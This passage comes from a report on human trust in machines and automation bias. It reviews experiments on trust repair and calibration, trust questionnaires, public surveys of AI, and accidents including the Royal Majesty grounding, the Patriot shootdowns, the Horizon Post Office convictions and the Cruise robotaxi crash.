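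The human adviser's loss of trust also counts against the idea that people readily forgive a person. When no AI was involved, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 without a mistake and 64 with one, even though the adviser corrected the mistake before it did any harm. The experiment didn't include a machine adviser that made the same mistake, so it can't show that people would have treated a machine better. It also didn't follow participants afterwards to see whether their trust recovered.

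### Whether trust in a machine is harder to regain

The closest test of this claim is Rieger and colleagues' experiment with simulated X-rays, in which trust in the AI, the human expert and the novice fell and recovered to a similar extent. De Visser's results suggest that attempts to repair trust can make up for much of a machine's disadvantage. The plant experiments, the study with 40 ratings and the work on repeated robot failures measured only trust in machines, so they can't be used to compare it with trust in people.

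This evidence gives no good reason to believe that people are generally less willing to trust a machine again than to trust a person again. But the studies are few and lasted hours or days at most, and no participant had to decide whether to go back to a machine that had hurt a patient.

Trust in a machine that people have switched off may still recover more slowly than trust in a colleague, because they will probably keep seeing the colleague at work and the colleague can ask for another chance. A hospital could address this by letting staff watch repaired software calculate doses for a week without using the results.

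### Restored trust and restored calibration

Trust repair usually counts as successful when trust ratings go back up, but higher ratings are an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify them. Suppose the pharmacy's software apologises for the 660 milligrams and the pharmacist's trust returns to 90, but nobody fixes the bug. The apology has made the pharmacist more likely to accept the next wrong dose. Explanations carry a similar risk, since the students in Dzindolet's study trusted an aid more after an explanation even when this wasn't warranted.

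An average trust rating can be accurate and still be dangerous. Suppose the software handles 1,000 orders, 950 with the child's weight in kilograms and 50 with it in pounds. It gets 99% of the kilogram orders right and all of the pound orders wrong, so it is right about 94% of the time. One pharmacist trusts every dose at 94%. Another trusts the doses based on kilograms at 99% and the others not at all. Both have the right average, but only the second will catch the 50 errors in the pound orders. The second pharmacist's trust has what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it reflects what each part of the machine can do. Temporal specificity is their term for how closely trust keeps up with changes in the machine's ability. It was poor among the people whose aid improved from 50% to 100%.

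Researchers rarely measure trust and reliance after an error. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and found that none had formally analysed calibration. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors and measured whether they still relied on it. Participants' reliance fell less than their stated trust, and they continued to follow the AI too much.

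A better test of repair would keep giving people advice after the apology or explanation, some of it right and some wrong. If they followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong, the repair would have improved their calibration. If they followed more of both, it would have restored their automation bias along with their trust.

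## Surveys and questionnaires on trust in machines

In surveys, about half of people say they are wary of trusting AI, yet most people use it regularly. The surveys mostly ask about AI in general, and someone can worry about its effect on society while still accepting the answers it gives them. This wariness may therefore not contradict the claim that people trust machines from the start.

### What a questionnaire measures

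A typical trust questionnaire lists statements about machines and asks how strongly people agree with each. The 2021 review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* warns that researchers measure several different things and call them all trust. Some questions ask people to judge the machine, such as whether it is competent. Others ask about a person's general readiness to trust machines, or their willingness to depend on a particular one. People's answers to any of these questions can differ from what they do.

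A pharmacist might strongly agree that the dosing software is usually right and still recalculate every dose, because a mistake could kill a child. According to the review, a person's general readiness to trust matters less as they gain experience with a particular machine. A questionnaire about trust in machines in general should therefore predict the pharmacist's behaviour better on the first morning with the software than after it has calculated five hundred doses correctly.

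### Perfect machines and broken machines

In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire for the schema that measures high expectations and the all-or-none belief separately. In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and rated their trust. People with a stronger all-or-none belief lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations didn't predict the loss. This fits the earlier calculation, in which only an all-or-none belief made trust collapse.

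Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, give a sample statement for each belief:

- High expectations: "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions."
- All-or-none belief: "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

Someone could easily agree with one of these beliefs and not the other. In the two original samples, the correlations between them were 0.05 and 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Merritt's team therefore suggested treating them as separate beliefs and measuring the schema with the all-or-none part alone.

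The correlation was much higher, at 0.60, when Merritt and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 475 online workers in the later study. But people's answers to statements about the same belief didn't agree well with one another in that sample, so it is still uncertain how closely the two beliefs are related. Gibson and colleagues have since published an updated version of the questionnaire.

On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the online workers averaged 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for the all-or-none belief, so they leaned slightly against both. But they averaged 3.92 on a separate questionnaire about trusting machines, which included the statement "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". This supports the standard account's claim that people are willing to trust machines from the start, but undermines its usual explanation that they do so because they believe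 machines are perfect.

Workers with higher expectations of automation tended to say they would check it less often if they were busy, for example while riding in a self-driving car (a correlation of −0.25). The all-or-none belief was not reliably related to checking. High expectations might therefore contribute to automation bias before an error, and the all-or-none belief to the loss of trust afterwards. However, the workers were only predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations.

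None of this shows that people judge machines more harshly than they judge each other, because some people may be unforgiving of everyone. To compare the two, the questionnaire would need matching statements about people, such as "If a colleague makes an error, then they are incompetent".

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) combined a survey with an experiment to compare people's opinions of AI with their behavior. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

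Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

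The researchers expected people with a little experience of AI to defer to it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. They scored people's familiarity with AI from what they had heard or read about it, their knowledge from two quiz questions, and their experience from programming and using AI applications. A statistical model then estimated how often people would change their answer after advice from the AI:

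| Background in AI | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise is better supported than the fall. In the model for the combined score, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, the part that depends on background is:

change in the log odds of switching = 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

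This curve peaks at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The 16% seems to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, for which the same formula gives about 19%. In the unadjusted averages, switching peaked at a lower score, close to the sample's average of 0.22. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the survey included few people who knew much about AI.

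Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the recommendations were right. The share of changes that corrected an error is a better sign of calibration. Among participants who did badly in the practice rounds, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. Those with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

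The comparison with human advice does little to support the claim that people generally trust machines more than humans. Participants changed their answers most often in response to the human analyst when the adviser was well tested and trained, but more often in response to the AI when the adviser was still in training. Similarly, in the experiments on initial trust, people preferred a machine to a novice but not to an expert.

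### Similar trust scores, different behaviour

In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or under and had attended university.

The cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it much less often. After adjustment for trust, practice scores and other differences, the estimated rates were 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. A person's trust score did not predict whether they would follow the wrong advice.

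The questions behind the trust score help to explain this. Participants said how far they agreed with seven statements, including that AI is exciting, that it is dangerous, that they find it "sinister" and that organisations use it unethically. Only one was about whether AI is more accurate than humans. More of the public agreed with that statement than disagreed, by about 27 percentage points, while more of the cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. The cadets were also much less likely to find AI sinister. Combining the answers into one score hid the difference in opinion that mattered most for deciding whether to follow the AI's advice.

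The cadets' training may have made them more careful, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study can't establish this. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more common.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This figure probably includes people whose first answer was already right, so it is poor evidence that people often rejected a correction they needed. For the public, the figure comes from 1,592 rounds. That is close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 1,580 (702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45% of rounds). Advice that is right half the time should contradict someone's first answer in only about half of those rounds, or 790.

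### What the public says about AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest recent survey. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. But 72% accepted the use of AI, and 66% used it regularly.

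The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes more than half of people as "unwilling" to trust AI. That is too strong, because this 54% includes people who were unsure. Being unsure about AI as a whole may be sensible, since some AI systems are reliable and others aren't.

People in emerging economies trusted AI more and used it more than people in advanced ones:

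| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |

National attitudes or economic hopes could be the reason, but training may also contribute. Across the survey, people with AI training reported more trust, as did people who were younger, university-educated or earned more. Training might increase trust, or people who already like AI might be more likely to seek training.

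In the United States, people are using AI more but remain pessimistic about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In the survey, 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. Asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative, 16% positive, and 31% equally positive and negative. People were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive.

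Younger Americans use AI more but also worry about it more. Among adults under 50, 57% used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In comparisons between groups of countries, by contrast, heavier use of AI goes with more trust. The two surveys asked different questions, which may partly explain the difference.

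### AI in general and the tool at hand

Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A pharmacist could share both worries and still trust dosing software to calculate correctly. Answers about people's own use of chatbots were much more favourable. Among all adults, 28% (more than half of chatbot users) said that chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% said that chatbots made them less informed.

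Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. This may help explain why so many people use systems they say they are wary of. Widespread distrust of "AI" is therefore weak evidence against high initial trust in a particular tool.

However, using a tool doesn't prove that someone trusts it. Half of the employees in the global survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Others may use it only for tasks where mistakes don't matter, or check everything it produces.

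Two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This is a sign of automation bias outside the laboratory, among people who mostly hesitate to say they trust AI. But the figures are self-reported, and they don't distinguish people who occasionally skip a check from those who never check. Skipping a check is also not necessarily unwise, for example when an employee accepts an AI's suggested title for a meeting.

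The surveys are also poor evidence about initial trust because most respondents in the global survey already used AI. Their answers reflect what they have seen it do as well as what they first expected. The figures don't include answers to a matching question about people, so we don't know whether more than the 46% who are willing to trust AI systems would trust a stranger to do the same work.

Questions about a named tool and a particular task more closely resemble the decisions people make. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 on average, and the others at 2.85. Using it may build trust, but people who trust it are also likely to use it more.

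Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than those who didn't (3.06 against 3.35), though the difference was barely statistically significant. General familiarity with language models made no difference. So hours spent with a tool and knowledge of how it works may affect trust in opposite ways, and combining them into one survey measure of "experience" could hide both effects.

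The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and much less for producing citations. Those who trusted its citations more also tended to trust it more overall, and this was the strongest such relationship in the study. Bouyzourn and Birch treat this as a sign of automation bias, but it is a correlation between two of the students' opinions, and the survey didn't test whether any students had used a false reference.

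In an interview, one postgraduate student described trusting ChatGPT to gather information until looking up its references and finding that they didn't exist. The student stopped trusting it for more complex work but still trusted it for basic tasks such as correcting grammar. The error reduced this student's trust mainly in the kind of work where it had occurred, but one interview can't show how most people react.

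## Accidents and failures of systems in use

Accident reports describe how people rely on machines at work, where a mistake can kill people or send an innocent person to prison. They are a poor guide to how common automation bias is, because investigators write them only when something has gone wrong. If the officers on ten ships notice a faulty position display and those on an eleventh don't, investigators will probably write a report only about the eleventh. Someone who read only these reports would overestimate how often officers fail to check.

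Readers of a report also already know which signal mattered, while the people involved had to pick it out from many that didn't. An accident happens only once, so nobody can find out what the same people would have done if a colleague had given them the same wrong information. Experiments are better on all these points, but they rarely cover more than the person at the screen, whereas a good accident report can trace a failure back through years of decisions about design, training and money.

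### The Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

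According to the NTSB, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading but does not account for the sideways push of wind and current. The display showed the ship on its planned route while it drifted slowly west. This lasted more than 33 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See give.

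The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second in total, and the letters "SOL" and "DR" stayed on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what these letters meant but testified that they hadn't seen them. Nobody had connected an external alarm to the receiver, although it had a switch for one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers hadn't programmed it to detect this. The autopilot would have sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position had differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoned estimate. But both devices were now using dead reckoning, so the two positions matched.

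The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position using signals from radio stations on land, and it was showing the correct position when the ship ran aground. The navigator compared it with the GPS at about 12:30 on the first day, roughly 20 minutes before the cable failed, and the two agreed to within about a mile. After that, the officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers again at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found a difference of only about a mile. This is hard to believe, because an error that grew steadily to 17 miles would have been about 14 miles by then.

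That evening, the officers had several other chances to notice the problem:

| Time | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | A radar target appeared where the officers expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took it for the buoy, though the sun's glare kept him from seeing it |
| About 8:30 p.m. | A lookout reported a yellow light | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
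| Soon afterwards | Both lookouts reported high red lights | The same |
| By 9:45 p.m. | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master, the ship's captain, that he had seen it |
| After 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| 10:25 p.m. | The ship ran aground | |

The second officer said he reported seeing the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and perhaps the radar had missed it. This clearly supports the claim that people follow machines without checking. The officers had a second source of information but barely used it, like the students who followed the monitor without looking at their gauges.

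The red lights look like an obvious warning in hindsight, because they were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see from 30 miles away. But the lookouts reported lights without saying that the ship was off course, and the second officer had been standing watch alone on this ship for only three weeks. His failure to act on three reports in under two hours is still hard to excuse, and the NTSB listed it among the causes.

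It is less clear that the crew trusted the machine more than they trusted people. The master said he did not check the position himself because the map on the radar showed the ship on track and his officers said they had seen the buoys. So he believed a false report from a person as readily as a false display. The officers' reports also depended on the GPS, so the map and the reports seemed to confirm each other but were really a single source.

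The accident provides little evidence about initial trust either, because the master and chief officer had worked with this equipment since 1992. The NTSB also blamed the cruise line's training and procedures and the design of the bridge system. The autopilot's maker said nobody had told the company that the GPS receiver would fall back on dead reckoning.

### Patriot and AEGIS

In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army used Patriot missile batteries to defend against ballistic missiles. Patriot's computers classify the objects on its radar and display them to the crew as icons. The system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them, according to MIT Technology Review. The software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three aircrew, according to Hawley's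 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

The crews had much less information to check the machine against than the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the coded identification signals had performed very poorly. Data links between air defence systems were also inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". If a ballistic missile was coming, the crew had very little time to decide.

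Real missiles were also far rarer than friendly aircraft. US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units therefore shot down a friendly aircraft on fewer than one in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the targets they fired on were friendly. As with the alarms about rare dangerous prescriptions, overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a particular warning was right.

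Hawley traces the errors to decisions made long before the war. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified targets, but operators' training didn't cover this. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley describes the result as automation bias but warns against putting much of the blame on the crews, who in a sense did what the Army had trained them to do.

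The shootdowns are weaker evidence about human psychology than they first appear, since soldiers who follow a machine because their instructors taught them to may be showing obedience as much as trust. The cause of each shootdown is also uncertain, because the Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish it.

Some Patriot crews had doubts about the software. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery during the war. Riggs said that operators' screens showed ballistic missiles that were really friendly aircraft or nothing at all, and that the operators wondered whether the targets were real. If people generally abandoned machines after one error, such crews should have stopped relying on Patriot. However, Riggs accompanied only one battery, and his account doesn't establish that the crews who shot down the two aircraft had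 seen such errors.

Relying on the system also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, though it recommended giving operators more control. A slower, more sceptical crew might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy's air defence system for ships. Both can identify and attack targets automatically or leave these decisions to people. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy had several sailors help identify each target and warned them that the identification equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules can encourage or discourage automation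 bias.

In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target, so requiring human approval did not prevent these attacks.

The Navy's approach also did not prevent a worse disaster. In 1988, the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, relied too little on AEGIS. They reported a military aircraft that was descending, although the system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

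The comparison between the Army and the Navy is suggestive, but it involves different wars. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so its warnings may reflect what the Navy learned from the *Vincennes* and are weak evidence of what that crew had been taught. The manual also includes an instruction to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and sailors can't get the correct identification signal, so sailors who distrusted their equipment would not necessarily have been slower to fire.

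### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office began using an accounting system called Horizon in its British branches in 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

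The main evidence for the defence was the word of the accused, who often insisted that they had taken nothing. Records of faults in Horizon also existed, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held them. In December 2019, a High Court judge concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*).

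Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a case of automation bias, because people preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had become thieves rather than that the software was wrong. But each court saw only one case, in which theft was plausible. As with Patriot, software that is right about nearly every branch can still be wrong about many of the people it implicates, so a court that knew only how rarely Horizon failed would be far too confident of a defendant's guilt. The Post Office was much better placed than any court to notice the pattern.

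The law made it harder for defendants to challenge the software. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament then repealed that section, leaving a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Defendants can rebut the presumption, but a sub-postmaster who only denied taking the money had not identified a fault in the program, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records that might reveal one.

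Sources disagree about how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the sub-postmasters' convictions. Bentham's Gaze states that the Post Office relied on it. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its writer knows, nobody quoted the rule in a case against a sub-postmaster. Both could be right, because a rule about who has to prove what can affect a trial without anyone quoting it.

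DIGIT reports that the British government attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. If Post Office officials knew about Horizon's faults and concealed them, they were exploiting judges' and juries' trust in computers rather than succumbing to automation bias themselves. They had money and the organisation's reputation to protect.

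Members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption in March 2026. Their amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have allowed contested computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a minister's letter describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that criminal justice still functioned there.

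Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government seemed willing to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Arbuthnot said this left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, according to Parallel Parliament. The UK Parliament has since passed the bill as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026*.

New rules may not be enough to remove the presumption about computers. The minutes of the committee that writes the rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), record no discussion of computer evidence. They do record the committee's view that its rules can't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so if the same reasoning applies, the committee could make it easier to challenge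 a computer's output, but only Parliament or the higher courts could abolish the presumption.

Of the four cases, Horizon comes closest to a choice between trusting a machine and trusting a person. But the people were suspects with an obvious reason to deny the charge, and a court might have been just as ready to believe a human auditor who reported the same missing money. Trust in Horizon also lasted for years despite its errors. Anyone who assumed that the software was right would take each false shortfall as evidence of another dishonest sub-postmaster, so the errors gave them no reason to trust it less.

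The dispute has since spread to Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. The first Capture conviction has gone to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing the appeal. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

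### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. After it stopped, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that her legs had been visible to one of the taxi's cameras, but the software failed to recognise that she was there.

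The Cruise accident is relevant to the claim that people punish a machine severely for one error. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the United States and recalled 950 cars to change the software. The accident doesn't show whether people follow machines without checking, because no one in the car was relying on the machine's advice.

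But the department both considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. It said Cruise had shown officials a video of the collision that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the company had tried to show the whole video at meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had interfered and staff had not described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

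In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its first crash reports to the federal road safety regulator had left out that its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. In November, it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December, citing the cost and growing competition.

The suspension was a response to both the machine's driving failure, a violation of ability, and people's incomplete disclosure, a violation of integrity, so we can't tell from it what consequences Cruise would have faced for the dragging alone.

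The human driver hit the woman first and then fled the scene, but the public debate was mostly about the robotaxi. There were reasons to treat the two differently. They made different mistakes, and California couldn't suspend the licence of a driver whom nobody had identified. The robotaxi's mistake was also more likely to recur, like the pharmacy software's pounds error, because every Cruise car ran the same software.

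The treatment of Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, suggests that regulators don't ban robotaxis after every accident. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permits, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles. Waymo recalled its software several times, including in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to the federal regulator the same day, and the regulator opened an investigation but did not immediately take the cars off the road. Openness may have helped Waymo, but so may the fact that nobody in these incidents was hurt as badly as the woman in San Francisco.

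Regulators have also been more lenient when a human driver remains responsible. Kahn and colleagues describe an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. The federal regulator found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million cars for a software update that added warnings and checks, some of which drivers could turn off.

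Public opinion didn't collapse after the Cruise accident either. In annual surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers who said they were afraid of riding in a self-driving car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, several months before the accident. It was 66% in early 2024 and 61% a year later. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Most drivers in the surveys had probably never ridden in a robotaxi, while Waymo's passengers had chosen to, so use could grow even while most drivers were afraid.
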